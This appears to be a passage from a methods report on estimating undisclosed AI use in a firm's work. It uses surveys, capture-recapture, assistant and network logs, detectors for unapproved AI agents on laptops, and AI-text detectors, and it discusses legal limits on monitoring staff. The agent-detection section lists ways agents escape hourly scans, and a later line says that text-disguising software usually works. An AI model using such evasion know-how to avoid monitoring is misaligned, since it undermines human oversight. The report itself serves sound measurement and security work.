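If the share of items matched the share of hours, 6.3% of the running example's 10,000 items, or 630, would be AI-produced. That is fewer than the 1,000 already in the register. The 15.1% rate for computing jobs would give 1,510, which leaves 510 hidden. But hours are a poor measure of items. An analyst can generate a four-page summary in ten minutes, and all of it counts as AI-produced. Another analyst may discuss a report with a chatbot for an afternoon and then write it without AI. A firm can use national figures on hours to check whether its estimate is plausible, but it has to ask its own staff what share of their finished items AI produced.

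### A worked estimate

Suppose again that the firm has 200 staff who deliver 50 items each per quarter. In an anonymous survey, AI users say they left 20% of their AI-produced items undeclared. The low estimate in the table uses that figure. The middle estimate assumes that staff admitted half of the undeclared items, and the high estimate assumes that they admitted a third. Nguyen and Goto found that about 40% of those who had cheated admitted it, a rate that would fall between the last two. The other ranges are illustrative.

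| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of staff who use AI for work | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Items those staff deliver | 4,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| Share of those items that are AI-produced | 25% | 30% | 40% |
| AI-produced items | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,400 |
| Share left undeclared | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Hidden items | 200 | 600 | 1,440 |
| True coverage if nobody checked them | 75% | 56% | 37% |

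The last row uses the register's 1,000 items and 900 reviews. The middle column gives the 600 hidden items of the earlier examples.

The share left undeclared affects the result most. With the other inputs held at their middle values, varying this share gives 300 to 900 hidden items. Varying only the share of items that are AI-produced gives 500 to 800, and varying only the share of staff who use AI gives 480 to 720. Because the estimate is a product of these inputs, the one with the largest ratio between its high and low values has the largest effect. The undeclared share triples from low to high, while the other two rise by 60% and by half. A firm with limited time for survey design should spend it on the question about undeclared items.

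The three inputs are also likely to be wrong in the same direction. A worker who conceals undeclared items in the survey may also claim to use AI rarely or not at all, which lowers the first two inputs as well as the third. The high column is therefore more plausible than it would be if the errors were independent.

The firm can test the estimate against its register. In the middle column, staff declared 60% of 1,500 items, or 900, which is close to the 1,000 in the register. The low column fails the test because its total of 1,000 AI-produced items includes 200 undeclared ones, yet the register already contains 1,000 declared items. Either more staff use AI than the low column assumes, or AI produces more of their work.

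The register also offers a shortcut. If staff leave a share s of their AI-produced items undeclared, the L items in the register are the remaining 1 − s, and so:

hidden items = L × s ÷ (1 − s)

With 1,000 registered items, undeclared shares of 20%, 40% and 60% give 250, 667 and 1,500 hidden items. The firm needs no data on how many people use AI or how often. But errors in the undeclared share, s, change the estimate more as s grows. Raising s from 20% to 30% adds 179 hidden items, while raising it from 60% to 70% adds 833.

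Both methods treat every undeclared item as hidden. If the firm also registers items from its licensed assistant's logs, the survey should ask which tool people used, so that the firm can leave those items out. If the two methods disagree widely, it is often because staff apply a different threshold from the one used for the register.

### Why half of workers is not half of the work

Headlines about how many workers hide their AI use invite the conclusion that the same share of AI work is hidden. The two shares are related as follows:

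hidden share = share of AI-produced items made by people who hide × share of those items that they hide

This formula does not include the number of people who hide AI use. In a hypothetical team of ten AI users who make 100 AI-produced items a quarter, five hide AI use and five declare everything.

| The five who hide AI use | AI-produced items they make | Share of those they hide | Hidden share of the team's AI work |
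|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional users who hide some items | 10 | 50% | 5% |
| Average users who hide some items | 50 | 50% | 25% |
| Average users who hide every item | 50 | 100% | 50% |
| Heavy users who hide every item | 90 | 100% | 90% |

Half of AI users hide their use in all four rows. The hidden share is also half only in the third row, where those who hide their use produce as much AI work as their colleagues and declare none of it. A claim about half of all workers, including people who never use AI, gives even less information about the hidden share.

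The first and last rows are plausible because AI use is very uneven. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports, from a survey of 38,375 American adults, that 45% of workers used AI for work at least monthly. The 9% of workers who said it saved them eight or more hours a week, about a fifth of AI users, accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. If hours saved are a rough guide to AI-produced items, the hidden share depends heavily on whether this small group declares its AI use.

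Heavy AI users have the most time savings to protect by hiding their use, but they may also be as comfortable disclosing it as the Microsoft engineers in Butler and colleagues' study. A firm can find out whether heavy users hide more by asking each respondent how many items they produced with AI, as well as whether they have hidden any.

### Asking about the last item

A firm can avoid most of the conversion by asking each worker about the last item they delivered. The worker chooses one of three answers: AI supplied less than half of the substance, AI supplied at least half and the worker declared it, or AI supplied at least half and the worker did not declare it. The share of workers who choose the third answer is an estimate of the share of delivered items that are hidden.

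If 12 of the 200 staff choose that answer, the estimate is 6%, or 600 of the 10,000 items. The 95% interval is roughly 3% to 9%, or about 270 to 930 items. If staff admitted only half of their undeclared items, the estimate doubles to 1,200. The firm should weight each answer by the number of items that person delivered in the quarter.

This question also works better than "have you ever" because it concerns a recent piece of work that the respondent can open and look at. Asking about the last five items would give more data from the same people, but one person's items tend to resemble each other, so five answers from one worker provide less information than one answer from each of five workers.

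The firm could use the third answer as the sensitive statement in a crosswise question, but with 200 staff the margin of error would be about plus or minus 12 points. An estimate of 6% would then be consistent with anything from no hidden items to about 1,800. Crosswise questions and list experiments are least useful when the behaviour is rare, and the share of items that are hidden is much smaller than the share of workers who have hidden at least one.

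Workers also can't report AI use that they have not noticed. Bick and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound because people may not think of automatic writing suggestions as generative AI. This underreporting probably has little effect on estimates of review coverage, because such suggestions seldom supply half of an item's substance.

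## Estimating the hidden share from tool and network records

Software records do not depend on what workers notice, remember or admit. A firm may already have several that are relevant to AI use, such as its licensed assistant's log and its staff's expense claims, but none of them counts work items directly.

### What each record counts

| Record | What it counts | What it can show | What it misses |
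|---|---|---|---|
| Log of the licensed assistant | Accounts and conversations | Who used the tool and when, and often the text | All other tools |
| Web traffic | Connections to AI services | Which services staff reach from company networks or laptops | Content, and phones and computers outside the company's control |
| Data-loss monitoring | Pastes, uploads and downloads | What went into or came out of an AI service, and under which account | Text that staff type or generate on their own devices |
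| Software on company devices | Programs, per user and machine | Which AI programs are present or running | Chatbots in a browser, and what became of the output |
| Expense claims | Payments | Who has a paid subscription | Free tools, and subscriptions that staff pay for themselves |

The assistant's log comes closest to a count of items, because someone can compare its text with the delivered document. It also covers phones and home computers, as long as staff sign in with their work accounts. The other technical records generally cover only the company's equipment, so they don't show the use of a personal account on a phone with mobile data.

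Web traffic records have gaps even for company laptops. Security teams usually find AI services by comparing traffic with a catalogue. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, point out that Microsoft's product for this lists more than 31,000 applications but can't discover one missing from the list. Encryption hides what staff send, and a connection to an AI provider doesn't by itself show whether it came from an approved program or an unapproved script. A model that runs on the laptop itself produces no outside traffic.

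Expense claims are the weakest of the five records. In Gillespie and colleagues' study, 70% of the regular AI users used free public tools, which generate no claims. A firm can at least learn from a claim for a chatbot subscription which tool to ask about.

### What monitoring companies report

Cyberhaven sells software that tracks how data moves through a company, so it gains when employers worry about uncontrolled AI use. Its *2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* (2026) uses records from 222 client companies with hundreds of thousands of employees in total. Cyberhaven's browser extension identifies which account a person is using. Personal accounts made up 32.3% of ChatGPT use, 24.9% of Gemini use, 58.2% of Claude use and 60.9% of Perplexity use.

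Cyberhaven lists among its key findings that one-third of employees use AI through personal accounts, and Claims Journal repeated the claim. The closest figure in the body of the report is 32.3%, which is a share of ChatGPT use, not of employees. In the median company, only 33.4% of employees used AI tools at all, so if a third of all employees there used AI through personal accounts, nearly every AI user would have to do so.

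Another seller, the security company Akamai, reports a higher figure. Akamai has bought LayerX, whose software monitors AI use in browsers. In *Shadow AI, Rogue Agents, and Data Leaks*, Gomez (2026) writes for Akamai that nearly half of workplace AI conversations use personal accounts. Akamai also found that a relatively small group of heavy users has far more conversations than everyone else, so the conversations on personal accounts could come from much less than half of users. Some workers may also disclose the AI use on their personal accounts.

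The share of employees using AI can also stay level while the volume of use grows. In a six-month update, Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption and Risk Report* (2026) puts the share of employees using AI web applications at 35% to 36% from January to May 2026 and 37.7% in June. Movements of data into and out of those applications rose 80%, from 21.2 million in June 2025 to 38.1 million in June 2026. These are totals across Cyberhaven's customers, so new customers may account for some of the growth.

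Counting data movements doesn't give the number of work items either. Cyberhaven calculates that the average employee enters sensitive data into an AI tool once every three days, and that 39.7% of interactions involve such data, which implies a little under one interaction per employee per day. A firm with 200 staff would then have more than 10,000 interactions a quarter, more than the total number of items in the running example, including those that people wrote without AI.

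The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned about shadow AI on 7 September 2026. According to ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'*, the agency expects staff to keep adopting new AI services before employers have assessed them, especially as the services become cheaper, and says the resulting risks "can be hard to identify". Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* reports that the agency wants employers to reduce shadow AI rather than try to eliminate it, partly because they can't block every tool.

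The warning is useful advice about gaps in records, but it isn't independent evidence of how common unapproved use is. The NCSC cited Microsoft's survey figure of 71% for that.

### Detecting AI agents on company laptops

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as editing a file or running a command, and carries them out on the user's computer. Canale and Soulis studied whether an employer can find unapproved agents on Windows laptops, and released a free detector in November 2026.

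The AI tools an employer might find can be sorted into nine classes. Some are commercial products, such as coding agents, desktop assistants and code editors with built-in AI. Others are programs for running a model locally, AI browsers, software kits for building agents, and the supporting programs that agents use. Home-made agents are the hardest to find, as they are often scripts of a few dozen lines that call an AI service and act on the reply.

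The taxonomy has six layers of evidence: a program's identity, behaviour while running, network connections, installation records, settings, and history of use. On the test laptop, the commercial agent Claude Code left evidence in all six. A home-made agent left only a network connection and a command window, so an inventory of installed software would not include it.

Behaviour alone does not show whether a program is an AI agent, because many ordinary programming tools also connect to a remote service and run commands. Canale and Soulis call two programs behavioural twins if they behave identically and differ only in whether the remote service is an AI. A rule based on behaviour alone must therefore flag both or neither.

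Their program, Agent Detector, therefore checks both what a program does and which service it connects to. It scans the laptop every hour and compares connections with a catalogue of 39 tools and 184 entries for AI services. If a program connects to a known AI service and also runs commands, the detector reports a probable agent. It doesn't read prompts or documents, or block anything. The user has to acknowledge a notice about the employer's AI policy.

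To test the detector, the researchers wrote 12 artificial agents and 9 harmless programs, three of which behaved the same way as agents. They ran everything five times on one laptop and compared the detector with three simpler rules. They counted a program as flagged if a rule flagged it in at least three of the five runs.

| Method | Agents flagged (of 12) | Harmless programs flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
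| Match the program's name to a known tool | 0 | 0 |
| Flag a script that has a web connection and runs commands | 9 | 4 |
| Flag any program that has a web connection and runs commands | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

The perfect score overstates how reliable the detector is. The detector missed two of the agents in two of their five runs each, so it caught 56 of 60 appearances, or 93%. Because the test included only 12 agents, the 95% interval around the perfect score runs from 74% to 100%. The researchers had also corrected the detector after earlier versions failed on five of the test programs, and they scanned within seconds of each agent's start, when evidence is freshest. With administrator rights, which are closer to normal deployment, the detector found 11 of the 12 agents.

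Canale and Soulis acknowledge these limits and measured some of them. The detector missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one inside a virtual Linux system, and one that reached its model through an unlisted intermediary. They scanned an agent with intermittent connections at 40 random moments and detected it 15 times (38%). If each hourly scan independently had the same chance of detecting that agent, someone who ran it through three scans would have a 76% chance of appearing in the records at least once. For AI services that share internet addresses with other sites, the detector could identify a continuing connection for five minutes at most.

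Even a perfect version would miss most of the likely hidden items in the running example, because it excludes web browsers by design, where an analyst would normally use a chatbot, and can't cover personal devices. It also reports one finding per tool and user, no matter how many items the tool produced that quarter.

Unapproved agents may still be uncommon in some industries. In *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a study of critical infrastructure, participants covering 27 organisations said unapproved AI use was widespread but consisted almost entirely of people chatting with a model. They reported no evidence of unapproved agents, but they may have missed them because home-made agents are hard to find.

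### From a session to a finished item

A firm that wants to know which items AI produced should start with the items and search for related AI sessions. For each delivered item, someone identifies the author and the days they worked on it, then looks for their AI sessions on those days. They then compare the AI's output with the finished item and decide whether the AI supplied at least half of the substance.

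The timing of chatbot use is weak evidence that AI contributed to a particular document, because an analyst may have several documents open at once. A record of the analyst copying text from the chatbot into the document is stronger evidence, though the analyst may have deleted the text later. Passages that match the chatbot's output are stronger still, but heavy rewriting can remove them even where the analysis came from AI. In doubtful cases the firm has to ask the author.

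Many sessions lead to no item at all. Suppose the firm's licensed assistant records 5,000 conversations in a quarter:

| What came of the conversation | Conversations |
|---|---|
| The worker got an answer, or discarded the draft | 2,900 |
| AI corrected or shortened text that a person had written | 1,200 |
| The worker was testing the tool or using it privately | 100 |
| AI helped to supply at least half of an item's substance | 800 |

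If each item took two or three conversations, the last row might represent 300 items. These numbers are invented, but real sessions can outnumber items by as much. Cyberhaven found that developers at companies with more than 100 Claude Code users launched it 6.45 times per machine per day. This is about 400 launches a quarter, while the average worker in the running example delivers 50 items.

In the invented case, the firm traced 6 items for every 100 conversations. Applying that rate to visits to unapproved chatbots would give a rough guess at best, because staff may use other tools for different tasks. At that rate, 2,000 conversations would give an estimate of 120 items. Ailie Murray, the employment lawyer quoted in Claims Journal, described a grey area over whether people use a personal ChatGPT account to build general knowledge or to complete work tasks.

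### Capture-recapture

With two incomplete lists of AI-produced items, an analyst can estimate how many such items are on neither. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see what share of a second catch has marks. If a tenth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

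Suppose one division of the firm has 400 items that staff declared as AI-produced. Separately, the firm traces 300 AI-produced items through tool records, and 150 of them turn out to be among the declared ones. Half of the traced items were therefore declared. If the same is true of all AI-produced items, the 400 declared items are half of the total:

estimated total = declared × traced ÷ on both lists = 400 × 300 ÷ 150 = 800

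The two lists together contain 400 + 300 − 150 = 550 different items, so about 250 of the estimated 800 are on neither. If the firm adds the traced items to its register, only those 250 remain hidden. If reviewers have checked 495 of the 550, reported coverage is 90%, but coverage on the strict count is 495 ÷ 800, or about 62%.

The simple formula tends to overestimate when few items are on both lists, and it fails if none are. The Chapman correction reduces this problem by adding one to each count and subtracting one at the end:

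estimated total = (declared + 1) × (traced + 1) ÷ (on both + 1) − 1

In this example, the correction gives 401 × 301 ÷ 151 − 1, or about 798, which is close to the simple formula's 800. The correction matters more for a small team. With 20 declared items, 15 traced items and 2 on both lists, the simple formula gives 150 and the corrected one gives 111.

The standard error of the Chapman estimate is the square root of:

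(declared + 1)(traced + 1)(declared − both)(traced − both) ÷ [(both + 1)² × (both + 2)]

The standard error for the division is about 36 items, so the 95% interval is roughly 727 to 869. Coverage on the strict count would then be between 57% and 68%. The interval accounts only for chance error and assumes that the method's conditions hold.

Both lists must cover the same quarter and use the same threshold for what counts as AI-produced, and the firm must match items between them correctly. If it misses 30 of the 150 matches because someone renamed the files, the estimate rises from 800 to 1,000 (400 × 300 ÷ 120). If 60 of the undeclared traced items were really below the threshold, the traced count should be 240 and the estimate 640 (400 × 240 ÷ 150).

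### Why open users make the estimate too low

The method also assumes that whether staff declare an item is unrelated to whether the firm can trace it. This is unlikely to be true. Staff who are open about AI tend to declare their work and use the licensed assistant, so their items often appear on both lists. Staff who hide AI use may avoid both the declaration form and the tools that keep records.

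The following invented case produces exactly the same lists as before, although the true total is 1,000:

| | Open staff | Private staff | All staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-produced items | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Declared | 300 (60%) | 100 (20%) | 400 |
| Traced | 225 (45%) | 75 (15%) | 300 |
| On both lists | 135 | 15 | 150 |
| On neither list | 110 | 340 | 450 |

The firm would again estimate a total of 800 items, with 250 on neither list, when 450 are really on neither. Nine-tenths of the items on both lists come from the open staff, which makes the lists look more complete than they are.

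If the firm could tell open staff from private staff, it could estimate each group separately and get the correct totals: 300 × 225 ÷ 135 = 500 for open staff and 100 × 75 ÷ 15 = 500 for private staff. In practice, it can't label people by how secretive they are. Separate estimates by department or type of work may capture some of the difference, provided each group has enough items on both lists.

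Dependence can also make the estimate too high. Staff who know that the licensed assistant records everything may not bother to declare what they make with it. Fewer items then appear on both lists, and the estimated total rises. A firm should find out how staff understand its rules before it assumes that 800 is a minimum.

### What a third list adds

With only two lists, the firm has no way to test whether they are independent. A third list makes a partial test possible. Suppose an outside interviewer asks staff in confidence which of their items AI produced, and matches the answers to the two existing lists without naming anyone. In the invented case, open staff name 40% of their items and private staff 20%:

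| Declared | Traced | Named in interview | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 57 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 93 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 83 |
| Yes | No | No | 167 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 48 |
| No | Yes | No | 102 |
| No | No | Yes | 112 |
| No | No | No | Unknown to the firm (really 338) |

Staff named 300 items in the interviews. They had declared 54% of the 105 items that the firm had also traced, and 43% of the 195 it had not. If declaring and tracing were independent, the two percentages should be about equal, so the gap means the firm's estimate of 800 is probably too low.

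A standard three-list formula takes such links between pairs of lists into account. It multiplies the number of items on all three lists by the three counts of items on exactly one list, and divides by the three counts of items on exactly two:

items on no list = (57 × 167 × 102 × 112) ÷ (93 × 83 × 48) ≈ 294

Adding the 662 items on at least one list gives a total of 956, much closer to the true 1,000 than 800 was. The remaining error arises because the formula assumes that the link between any two lists is equally strong whether or not an item is on the third. The firm can't test that assumption with three lists. The result can also vary widely when counts are small, because one of the seven numbers may be only two or three.

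Adding more lists does not help with items that cannot appear on any of them. Suppose the division also had 400 items that staff made on their own phones, never declared and would not mention to an interviewer. Only the last count in the table would change, and the firm cannot observe that count. Inspecting finished work can supply a list that misses different items, because it doesn't depend on which device the author used.

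### Limits on monitoring staff

In the EU, an employer that monitors staff must comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Canale and Soulis explain that a private employer would normally rely on its legitimate interest in securing its systems, because employees can rarely refuse freely enough for their consent to be valid. Public authorities can't rely on legitimate interest for their official tasks and need another legal basis. The employer must tell staff what it collects and collect only what its purpose requires. For software that scans every laptop every hour, Canale and Soulis advise employers to assume they need a formal privacy impact assessment.

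National law can add duties. In France, an employer must tell employees about a device before using it to collect their personal information. Employers with at least 50 employees must also inform and consult the works council before introducing monitoring. The French data protection authority generally considers permanent surveillance excessive.

These rules affect measurement as well as security. Canale and Soulis protect privacy by never reading prompts or documents, but a firm that wants to link sessions to items usually has to look at both. Even without content, hourly records form a timeline of when a person works with AI. A firm can reduce the intrusion by searching the logs only for a random sample of delivered items. Its estimate would be less precise, but it would not have to read most of its employees' conversations.

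Monitoring can also change what it measures. Canale and Soulis warn that employers who block tools they can't see push staff towards personal devices and web pages. Visible monitoring might well do the same, especially if staff expect discipline. Suppose staff in the first capture-recapture example, where the true total is 800, move 100 traced but undeclared items to their phones. The traced list falls to 200 while the overlap stays at 150, so the estimated total drops to 400 × 200 ÷ 150, or 533. The firm's estimate of hidden AI work would fall even though the actual amount had risen.

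The NCSC's advice to encourage open discussion of the tools staff want may therefore also help with measurement. According to an earlier NCSC post on unapproved technology in general, people rarely use it maliciously and usually start when approved tools don't let them do a task. A firm is more likely to get usable lists if it keeps measurement separate from discipline and tells staff so.

### Whether the EU AI Act requires records of unknown tools

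The EU AI Act does not require employers to keep a list of AI-produced work items. Its main record-keeping duty for organisations that use AI applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 26, organisations using these systems must keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. A chatbot that drafts a market summary is not normally a high-risk system, and an employer does not control the logs of an employee's personal account.

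The duty is also not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment of July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

It is unclear whether an employer is legally the "deployer" of a tool it doesn't know about. The Act defines a deployer as someone who uses an AI system under their own authority. One could argue that an employee who drafts a client's report acts for the employer, whichever tool they use. But an employer can hardly exercise authority over a tool it has banned or never heard of. Canale and Soulis decline to claim that the employer is the deployer in such a case.

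Deployers already have a duty concerning AI literacy, meaning their staff's understanding of AI. From 2 February 2025, they had to take measures to ensure sufficient AI literacy, as far as they could. The July 2026 amendment instead requires them to support its development. An employer could comply by training staff in the tools it has approved, without finding out which other tools they use.

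## Estimating the hidden share from finished work

Inspecting finished work can reveal AI-produced items that never appear in declarations or tool records. A firm can run detection software on all its unregistered items and correct the count for the software's errors. It can also draw a random sample of those items and find out how people made each one.

### Judging one document and estimating a share

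An AI detector scores how much a text resembles AI writing and flags the text if the score is above some cut-off. Its sensitivity is the share of AI-produced texts that it flags, and its specificity is the share of other texts that it leaves unflagged.

Suppose the 9,000 items that the firm treats as human work include 600 with undisclosed AI use, and the firm runs a detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98. The detector flags 480 of those 600 items and, by mistake, 168 of the other 8,400. A manager who believed every flag would be wrong about 168 of the 648 flagged items, or 26%, and would miss 120 items that did involve AI.

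The total is still useful, because the firm can measure how often both kinds of mistake occur. The flagged share is made up of correct and mistaken flags:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives the correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

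Here the detector flags 7.2% of the 9,000 items, so the estimate is 0.052 ÷ 0.78, or 6.7%. That is 600 items, which is the correct number, but the firm doesn't know which items they are.

The correction works best when the flagged share is large. If the same detector flags 24% of items, the estimate is 28%, and it would still be 27% if the specificity were 0.97. If the detector flags only 3%, the estimate is 1.3%, or about 115 items. With a specificity of 0.97, that estimate falls to zero, because the firm should expect as many false flags even if nobody had hidden any AI use.

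If the flagged share is lower than that, the formula gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the formula to a different classification problem, sets negative results to zero. Its confidence intervals account for uncertainty in the classifier's error rates by randomly redrawing both the rates and the data 10,000 times.

That uncertainty can be large. Suppose the firm tests its detector on 300 documents from before 2022 and the detector flags 6 of them. The measured false-positive rate is 2%, but with so few documents the true rate could plausibly be from 0.9% to 4.3%. If the detector flags 24% of current items, the estimate lies between 26% and 29%, but if it flags only 3%, the estimate lies between zero and about 240 items.

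### Testing a detector on the firm's own documents

A firm should not rely on a detector's error rates on standard test collections. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, set a free version of the Pangram detector to flag 1% of the human text in such collections. When they ran it on web pages from before 2022, which contained almost no AI text, it flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that combined English with another language. The mistakes clustered on particular sites, probably because page templates triggered them. A firm whose reports share standard passages could have a similar problem.

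Tests can also overestimate sensitivity if their texts overlap with the detector's training data. When Visokay and colleagues left out the overlapping texts, the measured sensitivity for fully AI-generated English fell from 0.899 to 0.725. After correcting for both kinds of error, they estimated that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Pangram's commercial version was much more accurate on old pages, flagging only 2 of 20,100.

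A firm can measure specificity on its own reports from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. To measure sensitivity, it can give current AI tools the briefs for some past reports, have staff edit the drafts as they normally would, and count how many the detector flags. It should repeat the sensitivity test when staff switch to new tools.

### The mixture method

It is possible to estimate the AI share of a large collection without classifying any document. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, did this for peer reviews at machine-learning conferences:

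1. They collected reviews from before ChatGPT and had an AI model write reviews of papers under the same instructions.
2. They counted how often each adjective appeared in human and AI sentences. From these counts they calculated P(x), the probability of a sentence's adjectives in human writing, and Q(x), the probability in AI writing.
3. They made test collections with known AI shares and checked that the method recovered those shares.
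4. They treated the new reviews as a mixture with an unknown AI share, α, and chose the α that made the observed sentences most probable.

In the last step, they maximised this sum over all sentences x:

Σ log[(1 − α) × P(x) + α × Q(x)]

In an invented example, "meticulous" appears in 1 of every 1,000 human sentences, 31 of every 1,000 AI sentences and 7 of every 1,000 sentences in a new collection. The AI share of the collection is then (7 − 1) ÷ (31 − 1), or 20%. This is the correction formula again, with a single word as a very weak detector. The full method combines the evidence from all the adjectives.

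In the tests, the estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the true share, while the best document-by-document detector in the comparison was off by up to 11.2 points. The researchers estimated that AI had written or substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for four conferences in 2023 and 2024. Using ChatGPT to correct the grammar of human reviews barely changed the estimate, but using it to expand bullet points into full reviews changed it noticeably. The method therefore suits a register that leaves out simple corrections.

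However, it measures the share of sentences, not of items. If AI wrote 10% of the sentences in the firm's unregistered work, it might have written 900 whole items or a tenth of the sentences in every item. In the second case, no item would reach the threshold of one half.

The method also needs checking on old documents. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, applied it to computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, and it attributed 13.1% of review papers and 1.9% of other papers to AI. They used these figures to correct their later estimates. Even after this correction, the estimate for review papers in 2025 was 28.2%, while Pangram flagged 43.3%.

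*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the application closest to office work. It attributed to AI up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases by late 2024, and just under 10% of the text in small firms' job postings. Growth seemed to level off during 2024, either because adoption had peaked or because newer models' writing was harder to distinguish from human writing. If the newer models were harder to detect, a firm using an old word list would now underestimate its AI share.

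### Detector accuracy for edited text

Detectors have become very good at recognising text that AI wrote from start to finish. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues compared Pangram with general-purpose AI models on 36,427 documents in *Frontier models need only one text* (2026). Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully AI-written documents. Of 9,687 human documents in English, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. At list prices, checking 9,000 documents of average length would cost roughly $240 with GPT-6.1 Sol, the cheapest of the leading models they priced, and $3,400 with Pangram. The firm would also need permission to upload clients' material.

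Results were weaker where a person had supplied the ideas and AI had written, rewritten or polished the prose. In a sample of 860 documents, six leading models detected the AI prose in 77% to 81% of such cases. The benchmarks count even the lightest AI edit as AI prose, so some of the missed documents had hardly changed. In one benchmark, the lightest edits altered a median of 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing, and neither definition matches a firm's own threshold of one half.

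The threshold also covers analysis, which a person can take from a chatbot and write up in their own words. When people wrote stories from an AI's ideas, the six models identified the source of the ideas in 30% to 98% of cases. Nobody has shown that the models would do as well on market summaries.

For a firm, flagging too much edited text may be a bigger problem than missing some. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had an AI model improve the prose of 642 published abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the edited versions, depending on the abstracts' age, and GPTZero's detector flagged 38% to 49%. The prompt asked for more than grammar correction, but a report that AI had only reworded would still contain a person's analysis and might well fall below the threshold.

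Suppose the 9,000 unregistered items include 600 hidden items and 900 that AI only refined. A detector that flagged 97% of the hidden items, 70% of the refined ones and nothing else would flag 1,212 items. Correcting for the 3% of hidden items it missed gives an estimate of about 1,250 hidden items, about twice the true number.

A detector that separates AI-generated text from human writing polished by AI would reduce this error. *SnapJudge* (2026) describes one for scientific writing. In a test on peer reviews, the detector labeled 90% to 100% of AI-written reviews as AI-generated, but at most 3% of human reviews that AI had polished. A firm would have to check whether it does as well on business documents.

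No detector estimate covers everyone who hides AI use, because some people disguise the text. Karr and colleagues found that software sold for this purpose usually works.

### Detector accuracy for code

Code detectors are much less reliable. *AICD Bench* (2026) tested them on two million code samples from 77 AI models in nine programming languages. The detectors did poorly on unfamiliar languages and models, and especially poorly on code that people and AI had written together, which is common in practice. When the test code differed from the training code, even the best method for telling human from AI code did worse than random guessing.

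The correction formula fails when a detector flags human and AI items equally often, because sensitivity and specificity then add up to 1 and the formula divides by zero. For code changes, a firm should rely on tool records and on asking the programmers.

### Detected use compared with disclosed use

Several studies compare what detectors find with what authors disclose. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran the detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. It flagged 9.1% as wholly or partly AI-generated. The researchers then read 200 flagged articles from different newspapers and found that 96.5% did not disclose AI use (95% interval 93.0% to 98.3%). False positives can't explain much of the 9.1%, since Pangram flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion articles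 from before ChatGPT.

Reporters, like office staff, write to deadlines for an employer, but the researchers looked for disclosure to readers. Only 14 of the 200 newspapers had a public AI policy. An editor may know about AI use that the newspaper doesn't mention, so the 96.5% figure is a better guide to what clients learn than to what is missing from an employer's register.

Journal authors are more like staff with a declaration form, because most journals require them to disclose AI use. In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, He and Bu (2025) searched 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76 (0.1%) disclosed AI writing help. In early 2025, the share of text that the mixture method attributed to AI was about 40 times the share of papers with a disclosure. The method could not separate polishing from drafting, and the search covered only the methods and acknowledgements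 sections, so the gap doesn't mean that 39 of every 40 authors broke a rule.

The gap was smaller at cancer journals. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, report that a detector flagged 23% of the abstracts submitted to ten journals in 2024, compared with 0.22% of those from before ChatGPT. Price (2025), in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*, quotes a Nature report that fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their AI use, although the publisher required it.

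How publishers ask about AI use seems to affect disclosure. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found AI disclosures in 7.0% of sampled articles from Elsevier, which asks for a separate declaration, and in 1.3% of articles from other publishers. But asking does not ensure disclosure. In *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues report that only 2.7% of 82,829 manuscripts submitted to JAMA Network medical journals, which ask authors directly, declared AI use. They consider under-reporting likely.

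Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found AI disclosure statements in 64% of the papers submitted to one 2026 computer science conference. Authors most often disclosed polishing text and editing code, so many of these papers would not count as AI-produced. A firm could likewise receive many declarations and still miss the items that AI produced.

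Detected and disclosed items can also overlap very little. Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, ran a detector on 7,251 articles in JAMA Network Open. It flagged 195, of which 6 disclosed AI use. Another 9 articles disclosed AI use but were not flagged, perhaps because AI had contributed less than 10% of the text, the detector's cut-off. Applying capture-recapture to these lists gives an estimate of 195 × 15 ÷ 6, or about 490 articles with AI text, but this estimate is unreliable because false flags inflate the first list and the overlap is only 6 articles.

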